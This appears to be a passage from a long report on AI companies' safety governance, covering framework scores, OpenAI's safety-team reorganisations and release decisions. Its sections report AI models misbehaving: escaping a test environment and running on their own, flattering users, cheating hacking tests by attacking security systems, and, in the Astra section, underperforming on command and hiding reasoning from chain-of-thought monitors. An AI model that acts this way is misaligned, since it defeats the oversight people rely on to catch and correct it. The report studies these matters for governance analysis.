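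Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, received 25% because its chief executive had delegated authority over risk to its chief scientist. OpenAI received 0%, though it has a similar arrangement, which critics dislike.

The two companies that scored 90% for a board committee also give their directors very different powers. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. At OpenAI, management makes the decision and the board may reverse it. Naver's rule as written is much stronger, because a launch has to wait for the directors, whereas OpenAI's directors have to notice a problem and step in. The criterion is a board-level body with an active role, and both companies describe one.

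OpenAI's other 90% is for its Safety Advisory Group. A high score on this criterion requires a body that has expertise in risk, meets regularly and advises management. The criterion does not cover who appoints the members, so the group could score 90% even though management chooses all of them. Management's right to decide without the group came up only under a separate criterion, on people who can challenge management, where OpenAI got 50%.

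The July 2026 reorganisation would not have changed these scores, because the framework's text stayed the same and none of SaferAI's governance criteria covers who safety staff report to. A company can therefore score 90% on board oversight even if the people who inform the board work for the chief research officer.

Total scores hide even more, because the criterion on an executive risk officer counts for only 1/120 of a company's overall score. It makes up a sixth of its subgroup, which is a fifth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. If OpenAI appointed a chief risk officer and described the job well enough to earn 90% on this criterion, its total would rise from 33% to 34%. Someone looking only at the ranking could easily miss what might be the company's most important governance change in years.

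A company's score can also change when its practices haven't. Google DeepMind named three councils in one version of its framework, then replaced their names with "appropriate governance function" in the next. SaferAI lowered the company's score for advice and challenge, although the councils may have kept meeting as before. A framework can also get credit for commitments the company doesn't keep. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on a model's tests and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that companies should put these practices in writing anyway. That seems right because regulators increasingly rely on the frameworks, but it means the scores measure accountability more than safety.

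A company that copied the best governance clause on each point from its competitors would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. This gap of 55 percentage points is the largest in any of the four groups, and it is hard to explain as a matter of wording. The gap for risk analysis is only 22 points, because even the best companies do badly. Nobody yet knows how to reliably estimate the chance that a new model escapes human control, so weak risk analysis is partly a scientific problem. But companies can hire internal auditors, as banks have long done, without any new research.

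### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies on expert judgement, whereas SaferAI uses a detailed scoring scheme. For the July 2026 edition of the institute's Index, staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains and sent each company 35 questions. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

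Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every domain. They could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement among the experts or an average of high and low grades.

In the domain called "Governance and Accountability", Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grade is based on one indicator for a company's legal structure and three for whistleblowing, with none for reporting lines. OpenAI's C reflects, among other things, the nonprofit's control of the company and the rules for employees who raise concerns. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published whistleblowing policies, but reviewers found that OpenAI's record did not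 match its policy. These findings are relevant to a safety reviewer who fears dismissal, but the grade does not measure who can overrule the reviewer.

The evidence on who decides is in another domain, "Safety Frameworks", where Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. In this domain, the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. SaferAI had given OpenAI 90% for the same group under the same version of the framework. Both judgements are defensible, since SaferAI credited OpenAI for having the group, while the Institute objected to how little the group can do. The objection is much more useful than the score to someone who wants to know whether reviewers can stop a release.

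The Index also urges Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer, set up an independent audit and clarify who makes decisions. The reviewers could not tell which body at the company could halt a release independently of the executives.

Under Meta's April 2026 framework, which is newer than the one SaferAI scored, the Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process of testing and reducing risks, supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, and approves releases. One executive is therefore in charge of both the safety review and the release decision.

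Anthropic's version from the same month gives the chief executive the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose greater risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Under the 2025 policy, they only had to receive the evidence. The rewritten policy also dropped Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally, and one reviewer thought that this retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". A single grade of B- does not show that Anthropic strengthened one of its rules about who decides while weakening its rule about when to stop.

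The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, about a month before OpenAI's reorganisation, so its notes still list Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese as the leaders of separate teams. The next edition could correct this without changing the governance grade, because OpenAI's legal structure is still the same. It would help if the institute asked each company who its head of safety reports to and who must approve that person's dismissal. Companies could answer both questions briefly, and a refusal to answer would also be informative.

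The choice of criteria affects even how the companies rank. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the Index gives Google DeepMind a C overall and Meta a D+. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their own focus on explicit commitments, since other raters also count things like published safety research. The Index also has an indicator for whether a company answered the institute's own survey. This is a reasonable measure of openness, but an organisation with a different agenda would be unlikely to choose it.

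### What experts recommended in 2023

Before anyone could score a company's framework, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts what AI companies should do, and reported the results in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They sent 50 statements to 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. About 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous capabilities, have testers attack their models, let third parties audit them, and restrict how people may use them.

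It is impressive that experts who disagree about much else agreed almost unanimously on these five practices, but a company could adopt all five and still let its chief research officer decide what to do about the results. The 41 people who did not reply may also have been less enthusiastic. The respondents were judging proposals, because Anthropic did not publish its first Responsible Scaling Policy until September of that year, so they could not yet know which practices would hold up when a large launch was at stake.

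Expert agreement did not lead companies to adopt audits either. Three years after almost every respondent endorsed third-party audits, the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Audits take time and can embarrass a company, so it is not surprising that expert opinion alone was not enough.

The survey, SaferAI's scores and the Index overlap, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence for independent risk officers and auditors. Jonas Schuett, who led the survey, had already proposed the three lines model for AI developers in 2022. Stelling and colleagues note that many of their criteria match practices that his respondents supported. The Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though its reviewers do their own grading. All three rely heavily on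 the assumption that what works in banks and power stations will also work at AI companies. That assumption may well be right, but none of the three tested it by comparing how companies with and without these safeguards behaved.

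## Case histories of safety teams that were moved, merged or dissolved

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff at least eight times between late 2023 and August 2026, and scores based on published frameworks would have missed almost all of these changes. These teams' histories are more relevant than those scores to whether reviewers can stop a release, but the evidence is messy, and much of it comes from people who had just left.

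As far as outsiders know, none of the eight changes removed a formal power to stop a model, but most of the teams had no such power to lose. The teams had staff, computing power and a leader whom senior managers might listen to, and they lost some or all of these.

### Superalignment and its computing power

In July 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders, and the researcher Jan Leike began leading Superalignment, a team whose goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. By December it was one of three groups that had replaced an older trust and safety division, whose head had stepped down that summer. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) lists the other two as Safety Systems, which worked on releasing models safely, and Preparedness, which assessed their dangers.

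Superalignment did research and had no published authority to hold back a model. Its main asset was a promise of 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If the company's computing power grew tenfold in that time, the pledge would amount to 2% of the later total. The team never received what OpenAI had promised, according to earlier reporting cited by Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry.

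The team also lost its best-placed ally on the board. Sutskever was a member when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and he lost his seat when Altman returned. In May 2024 he and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved Superalignment and moved its remaining researchers to other research teams. John Schulman, another co-founder, then led alignment work until he left for Anthropic in August, becoming the third leader of OpenAI's alignment research to leave in about three months.

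*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that some of the researchers who stayed could work on similar projects in their new teams. Dissolving Superalignment therefore did not end the research, but it removed the separate budget that the team could at least cite when others wanted the same chips.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence, and led its small AGI Readiness team. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, which then divided his team among other departments. Some of the team's projects went to the newer Mission Alignment team.

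Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on September 25, 2024, with Joshua Achiam in charge, and told staff that Achiam would report directly to him. The team was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. It had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI confirmed in February 2026 that it had given them other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Achiam became "chief futurist" and left the company five months later.

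Mission Alignment was probably not the successor to Superalignment, though journalists often describe it that way. It was tiny, it started four months after Superalignment ended, and its job was to promote a mission across the company rather than work out how to control a superhuman machine. It is relevant here mainly because its leader, Achiam, reported to the chief executive, as critics of the July 2026 merger might want a head of safety to do. This protected neither the team nor his job as its leader.

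### From Altman to Chen to Glaese

The Information reported that in March 2026 Altman told staff he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising money, supply chains and building data centres. According to a second-hand account of that article, the safety teams have answered to Chen since then. If so, the most important change in the reporting line came four months before the merger that attracted attention. It would have made the head of research the boss of the head of safety, who could previously take a disagreement between them to a boss they shared.

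The July merger placed Glaese between Chen and the head of safety systems. Saachi Jain, the interim head, is therefore at least two reporting levels further from Altman than her predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, apparently was at the start of the year.

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left. Shortly after the reorganisation, he told staff that he was leaving. He may have objected to the change or wanted to leave anyway. Gizmodo notes that there is no direct evidence for the harsher interpretation, that OpenAI was cutting back its safety procedures to release products faster.

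Besides the earlier role in launch decisions, Chen gave another reason for the merger in his memo to staff, which Zeff reported for Wired. He said OpenAI was training and releasing models more often, which caused "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

The second reason is stronger than critics tend to admit. Suppose a research department needs four working days to hand a model over to a separate safety department and get the first questions answered. That delay is a nuisance in a three-month release cycle, but it takes up a fifth of a four-week cycle. A shared manager could shorten it by having the safety staff start before the model is finished.

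But short cycles also make it harder for reviewers to say no. If every model has four weeks, a reviewer who asks for two more is asking for a 50% delay, and the person receiving the request is now responsible for keeping the schedule. This strengthens the critics' reply, summarised by The Next Web, that the merger gives safety staff less leverage. The newsletter aidatumpoint argued that this structure mattered much more than the number of safety leaders who left.

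Chen promised safety staff a role in "shaping" launch decisions. A safety researcher can shape a launch by persuading colleagues to add a filter or run another test, and still have no way to prevent the launch.

Glaese's background counts in favour of the merger. Before joining OpenAI, she led research at DeepMind on Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow safety rules. She would probably understand a worrying result faster than a manager who had only built products. However, her successor will inherit both responsibilities and may not have the same background.

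### The dispute over the preparedness team

Of these teams, Preparedness most resembled a safety reviewer, because it assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. Its leadership was unstable from the start.

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to a different job in its research organisation in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and stepped down in the spring of 2025 to become, in his own words, an intern on a team that was applying AI to healthcare. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change. A spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was now distributed across several teams. OpenAI had put the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, in charge of governing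 this work.

At the end of 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness. The post was within Safety Systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), so the new head would presumably report to Heidecke. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as the team's third head in under three years, after a gap of about ten months.

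In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after the company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Senior people in existing teams had taken over responsibility for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI called this "streamlining" before its stock market listing, according to the newspaper. CTech and other outlets repeated the same report, so their coverage is not independent evidence.

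OpenAI then denied disbanding its preparedness team. A spokesperson said the company still had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) added that the only change was that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. Engadget apologised for its first version of the story. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) kept its original text below a correction and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

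In both accounts, separate people are in charge of separate dangers and nobody below Jain is in charge of them all, so the accounts differ less than the word "disbanded" suggests. They disagree about whether a team without its own head is still a team, which matters little to a reviewer who wants to stop a model. It matters more that Jain now has to work out the overall risk herself while running the rest of safety systems.

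There is a decent case for splitting safety work among specialists. As TNW points out, colleagues can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, and specialists who work beside the engineers see more. But some dangers span more than one specialty. For example, a model that is fairly good at both hacking and improving itself might be more dangerous than a specialist in either area would conclude alone.

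The head of preparedness was also one of the people who could propose changes to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI has not said who, if anyone, took over that role from Scandinaro, who now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

OpenAI's spokesperson also called Jain "our head of safety", although Chen's memo had named her interim head of safety systems. She may have since got the job permanently, or the spokesperson may have shortened the title. An interim head usually has a weaker position than a permanent one, because she has to bring bad news to the manager who will decide who gets the permanent job.

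### Reporting lines before and after each change

The table covers the six changes whose reporting lines are most useful to compare. "None published" means that OpenAI had not publicly given the team a right to stop a release or a training run, although the team may have had influence in private.

| Change | Whom the head answered to before | Whom the head or successor answered to afterwards | Power to stop a decision |
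|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment dissolved, May 2024 | Unknown | Unknown; the work moved to other research teams | None published before or after |
| AGI Readiness dissolved, October 2024 | Unknown | No successor | None published before or after |
| Mission Alignment dissolved, early 2026 | Altman | No successor; unknown for Achiam as chief futurist | None published before or after |
| Altman gives up oversight of safety, March 2026 | Altman | Chen, by a second-hand account | No known change |
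| Safety merged with research, July 2026 | Chen, if that account is right | Glaese, who answers to Chen | No known change in July |
| Preparedness work divided, late July 2026 | Head of safety systems, according to the job listing | No single head; research leaders answer to Jain | No known change |

The last column shows that the chief executive or a designee had the final say on releases both before and after all these changes, which is a reason to be careful about claims that OpenAI "dismantled" its safety checks. In September 2026, after the merger, OpenAI also gave its head of safety a veto over training runs. This increased the post's formal authority within about two months of its demotion in the organisation chart.

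The columns on reporting lines show a more worrying change. The head of safety used to report to the chief executive and now reports to someone inside research, which makes the new veto harder to use.

### What staff said about the culture

Leike gave the best-known testimony. When he resigned, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Verge, *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*). He also wrote that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He is a strong witness on computing power because he led the team that needed it. Altman publicly agreed with him that OpenAI had a lot more to do, which is unusual for a chief executive whose employee has just criticised him.

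Leike made the same complaint to the Financial Times in August 2026. His later statement deserves less weight because he had by then worked for two years at Anthropic, a direct competitor, and could no longer see what happened inside OpenAI.

Brundage was milder, saying that no leading AI company, including OpenAI, was prepared for artificial general intelligence, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He left partly because the company restricted what he could publish. His statement is evidence about the difficulty of preparing for artificial general intelligence and about censorship, but he did not accuse managers of overruling a safety finding.

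Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 were left by August. He thought that those who left were "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products, and that the remaining staff had become increasingly marginal. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record but did not address the count.

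Losing 14 of 30 people in several months is a lot, but the figure is hard to interpret without the departure rate for OpenAI's other researchers, who also had generous offers from competitors. Kokotajlo had left four months before he gave the number, and he counted only people who worked on long-term dangers, not staff who worked on the safety of current products.

Two anonymous former employees told Obsolete more about authority than most of the named critics did. One of them, who had held a senior position, said that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". The phrase "onetime ally" in Palazzolo's headline suggests that his authority may have come more from Altman's trust in him than from the rules. If so, his successor could have received the same title but much less influence.

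The other former employee could never tell what OpenAI had promised about safety, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. If this was common, it would seriously weaken the company's system for reporting violations, because employees cannot report a broken promise they don't know about. OpenAI published a more detailed framework the day after Candela announced his move on LinkedIn, which may have helped.

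Some critics also praised the new framework. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left in late 2024 and warned that AI companies were taking a risky gamble. In April 2025 he wrote that he was "overall happy" to see the framework, but in the same post he accused OpenAI of quietly dropping a commitment to test specially trained versions of its models.

By 2026 the complaints were more about disorder. The Financial Times reported that repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff. In August, Wired reported that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. A confusing organisation can weaken a safety review even if everyone means well, because a researcher who finds something alarming has to know whom to call, and that person has to know that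 they are in charge.

It is harder to judge the safety leaders' performance from comments about their departures. Chen thanked Heidecke for his contributions, but managers nearly always thank people who leave. An unnamed source told Axios that the wave of executive departures was an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. That wave also included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, so the remark does not show that anyone thought Heidecke had done badly.

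The largest collection of documents on the subject comes from an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker. According to Tech Brew, it drew on memos compiled by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Notes from the time are better evidence than memories because they were written without hindsight. But Sutskever had tried to remove Altman, and Amodei competes with Altman, so both had reasons to record his failures more carefully than his successes.

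### Who speaks, and what else changed

People who leave a company are not a random sample of those who worked there. Suppose that 20 of 100 safety researchers think that managers ignore them and 80 do not. If half of the unhappy ones leave and a tenth of the others do, 18 people leave, and 10 of them are unhappy. A survey of leavers would then find that 56% think managers ignore safety, when the true figure for the whole group was 20%. Journalists would probably get a higher figure still, since someone who left happily for a better salary has little reason to phone a reporter. (These numbers are invented.)

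Employees' silence is also a poor guide to what happened inside a company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree in writing not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The next month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories offered few details. They may have had few to give, or the agreements may have kept them from saying more.

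These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The testimony is good evidence that some well-informed people at OpenAI thought safety work was losing out, but it can't show what share of the staff agreed.

It is just as hard to tell whether a leader's departure caused a reorganisation or resulted from it. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment and AGI Readiness around the time their leaders resigned, perhaps because it failed to replace them or saw no point in doing so. With Mission Alignment and the July merger, the leader left after the reorganisation. Either sequence could lead to a headline about another safety team losing its leader, but only the second looks like a decision to reduce a leader's role.

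In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business. Fidji Simo, who ran applications, stepped down because of her health, and Greg Brockman took on more of the company's commercial work. Release cycles were getting shorter, and models had broken out of a test environment. Any of these could be the reason if OpenAI's safety reviews got worse in August, and fear after the break-out could be the reason if they improved. OpenAI did slow down a model in early August, so someone there could still stop one after the merger, but according to TNW, the company did not reveal who made that decision.

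### Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Meta

Other companies have made similar reorganisations, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's resulted only from personal quarrels. In April 2024 Google moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said this would bring them closer to where the company builds its models. Chen gave nearly the same reason two years later. Both reasons are about information rather than who can refuse a launch.

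Microsoft's ethics and society team worked close to product development, helping designers apply the company's principles. It shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recorded meeting about the reorganisation, a vice president told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft laid off the team's last members in March 2023, the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported.

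Microsoft cut the jobs of the advisers who worked with designers but kept its Office of Responsible AI, the central office formally responsible for writing the company's rules. Product teams could still get those rules, but had fewer people to help them work out what the rules meant for a particular design. This single case is weak evidence against the view that safety staff gain job security by making themselves useful to product teams.

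Anthropic has stronger written rules on who decides, and people who were unhappy at OpenAI have often gone there, but it has had departures too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote publicly about how hard he had found it to let values govern actions, both at the company and in himself. He gave few specifics, and a worried resignation letter does not by itself show whether a reporting line is good or bad.

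Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the generative AI product group. The company said they would continue to work on responsible development. As with Superalignment, other teams absorbed the work, and outsiders could not tell whether anyone had lost the power to object.

Meta's later change is more informative because it affected reviewers' power to stop launches. Human reviewers had assessed new features for risks to privacy, young people and user safety, and product teams could not release an update widely until the reviewers approved it. In May 2025, NPR's Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team would then check for itself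 that it had met them.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. That may be a sensible use of reviewers' time if decisions are sorted correctly, since cosmetic changes don't need a committee's approval. But much now depends on how product teams answer the questionnaire, and former employees told NPR that those teams were under pressure to launch quickly and were not privacy experts.

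Meta's reviews covered features on Facebook and Instagram, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so they are only a rough parallel to OpenAI's. They show how a company can weaken a safety review without dissolving a team or changing who reports to whom. According to documents NPR obtained, decisions about products and data for users in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters. NPR's reporters suggested that European law might protect those users from some of the changes.

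## Release decisions: when safety findings stopped a model and when they did not

Within three months of merging its safety teams with research in July 2026, OpenAI delayed one model and cancelled the release of another. This is evidence that a safety team inside research can stop a launch, but it may be weak evidence, because many people outside the company also wanted it to slow down that summer. Earlier decisions give some idea of what happened to safety findings when there was less outside pressure.

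### The test of an early GPT-4 in India

In late 2022 Microsoft was preparing to add an early version of GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve OpenAI's most capable models before either company offered them to the public. Microsoft tested the new Bing on some users in India without that approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, described the episode to Kevin Roose of The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the Indian test had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that the test had mixed in results from an early GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed it beforehand. Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), adds that OpenAI's independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway as they left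 a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it at the meeting.

Microsoft skipped the review rather than overruling a finding, since no reviewer had found anything wrong with the model at that point. Kokotajlo also said that the joint board did nothing to stop the wider launch after hearing that the chatbot was behaving strangely. When Microsoft opened the new Bing to more people in February 2023, the chatbot insulted and threatened some of them, and Microsoft limited conversations to five questions.

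Two companies shared the joint board, so it was harder for one head of research to control than any of OpenAI's later safety teams. This independence did not help, because the board could act only on models that someone sent to it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar weakness.

### Two launches of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that the preparedness team had squeezed its tests into about a week to meet that date, and that OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

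The testers concluded that the model was safe enough. The Wall Street Journal later reported that they had worked from incomplete data and had no time to check their results, and that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. When OpenAI published its system card that August, it rated the model's persuasiveness just above the line between "low" and "medium". The company's rules at the time allowed it to release a model rated "medium", so a correct result in May would probably not have prevented the launch. But nobody knew this in May, and a more serious risk could also have gone undetected until after the launch.

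At the time, the preparedness team was separate and had a well-regarded leader, Aleksander Mądry, but the chief executive's team made the decision. The public record does not show what anyone recommended. If management fixes the launch date before testing begins, the reviewers' work can suffer even when no one overrules them.

In April 2025, a disagreement between testers and management at OpenAI became public. An update to GPT-4o had done well on the company's automated tests, and the users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update on April 25. The model flattered users and agreed with almost anything, including plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

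In May, OpenAI said that it had had to choose between the testers' doubts and the good results from users, and that launching the update had been "the wrong call". None of its pre-launch tests checked for flattery. In November, The New York Times reported that the doubts had come from the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and that the update had made people more likely to return to ChatGPT.

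This is the most informative case in the record, because the reviewers' judgement conflicted with a measure of commercial success and the commercial measure won. It resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers, whose measured results improve while something harder to measure gets worse. It also happened more than a year before the merger, so a separate safety organisation did not prevent it. (The testers were judging the model's personality and not, for example, its ability to help with an attack. A warning about weapons might have carried more weight.)

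After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and users were happy. This helped reviewers because they no longer needed to prove that a model had crossed a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, although managers still decided whether the reviewers' doubts were serious enough to block a launch.

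### A delay and a dispute before the merger

OpenAI had also delayed a model for safety reasons before the merger. In July 2025, Altman announced that its first open-weight model in years would miss a launch planned for the following week because the team needed to run more safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, publicly defended the delay on the grounds that anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so the developer cannot withdraw it after a mistake.

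OpenAI released the model about three and a half weeks later. In the model card, the company said that staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, and that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold. This is one of the few cases in which the group's conclusion is public. Altman announced the delay, but nobody has said who first asked for it.

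GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI released it, and critics said the company had skipped a safeguard its own framework required, protection against the model's misbehaviour when employees used it on a large scale. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it said this one had not been shown to do. In July, after two other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and worked on their own for days, Nolan (2026) returned to the argument in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has blown past its own red lines*.

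Reviewers and management may have agreed completely about GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute shows that a company can avoid a restriction by interpreting it narrowly, without overruling anyone. If Altman was still overseeing safety directly in February, as second-hand accounts of his later memo suggest, this happened under the reporting line that critics of the merger want to restore.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Mythos

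Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later, on April 16. The company said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested and red-teamed the model. Outside experts complained that the short report left out most of what they needed to judge the risks.

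Google published the report late, but its reviewers may have finished their work and approved the model in March. The company later disclosed that the model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, which meant that a successor might soon reach a dangerous level. Outsiders would have liked to see such a finding before millions of people had access to the model. Google has not said which of its safety councils considered the release or what it recommended, so the case is better evidence of how open Google is than of how much authority its reviewers have.

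In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, after its staff found that the model could discover and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, including the major operating systems and browsers. It instead gave access to a limited group of organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

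Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict the model. The decision therefore shows that its leaders were willing to do so voluntarily, but not that a reviewer could have forced them to. The chief executive had the final say, and no disagreement between him and the Responsible Scaling Officer has become public.

Restricting Mythos also had commercial advantages. It impressed the large customers Anthropic wanted, and a company with limited computing power might prefer to serve fewer people with an expensive model anyway. These advantages don't show that the safety reasons were insincere, but they made the decision easier than it would have been if Anthropic had only stood to lose sales of its best product.

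### Astra

On the evening of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded from results only a few days old that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. By then the safety teams were part of Mark Chen's research organisation.

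The later tests confirmed the suspicion. Staff asked Astra to exploit 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws while doing so. In another assessment, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a single file, OpenAI wrote on September 1.

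OpenAI then had to show that it could release such a model safely. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Staff also gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests and Astra never did.

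OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after announcing that the model was Critical and 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a small group of testers got access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Everyone else received a more restricted version, with monitors that could stop a task if the model seemed to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI admitted that these monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

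It is hard to say how long the safety review delayed the launch. OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks, but it had never published an original launch date. The safeguards also took a lot of work during the 27 days, so the model was not simply finished and awaiting a decision.

OpenAI released Astra despite one important adverse finding. The company's monitors work partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When staff told Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage.

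OpenAI justified releasing the model anyway by arguing that Astra did these things only when told to and otherwise respected restrictions much better than Sol. The argument is reasonable, but the same finding weakens some of the evidence for it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags depended on the model's written reasoning, the drop could be partly because Astra wrote less that a monitor would flag. The cheating test is more convincing because it measured what Astra did, although a model capable of recognising the test could have passed it too.

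A reviewer could have made a serious case for delaying the launch over this finding, but the public does not know whether anyone did. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result, which it could have described much more vaguely. The publication suggests that nobody above the safety team tried to hide it.

### Whether the board committee cleared Astra

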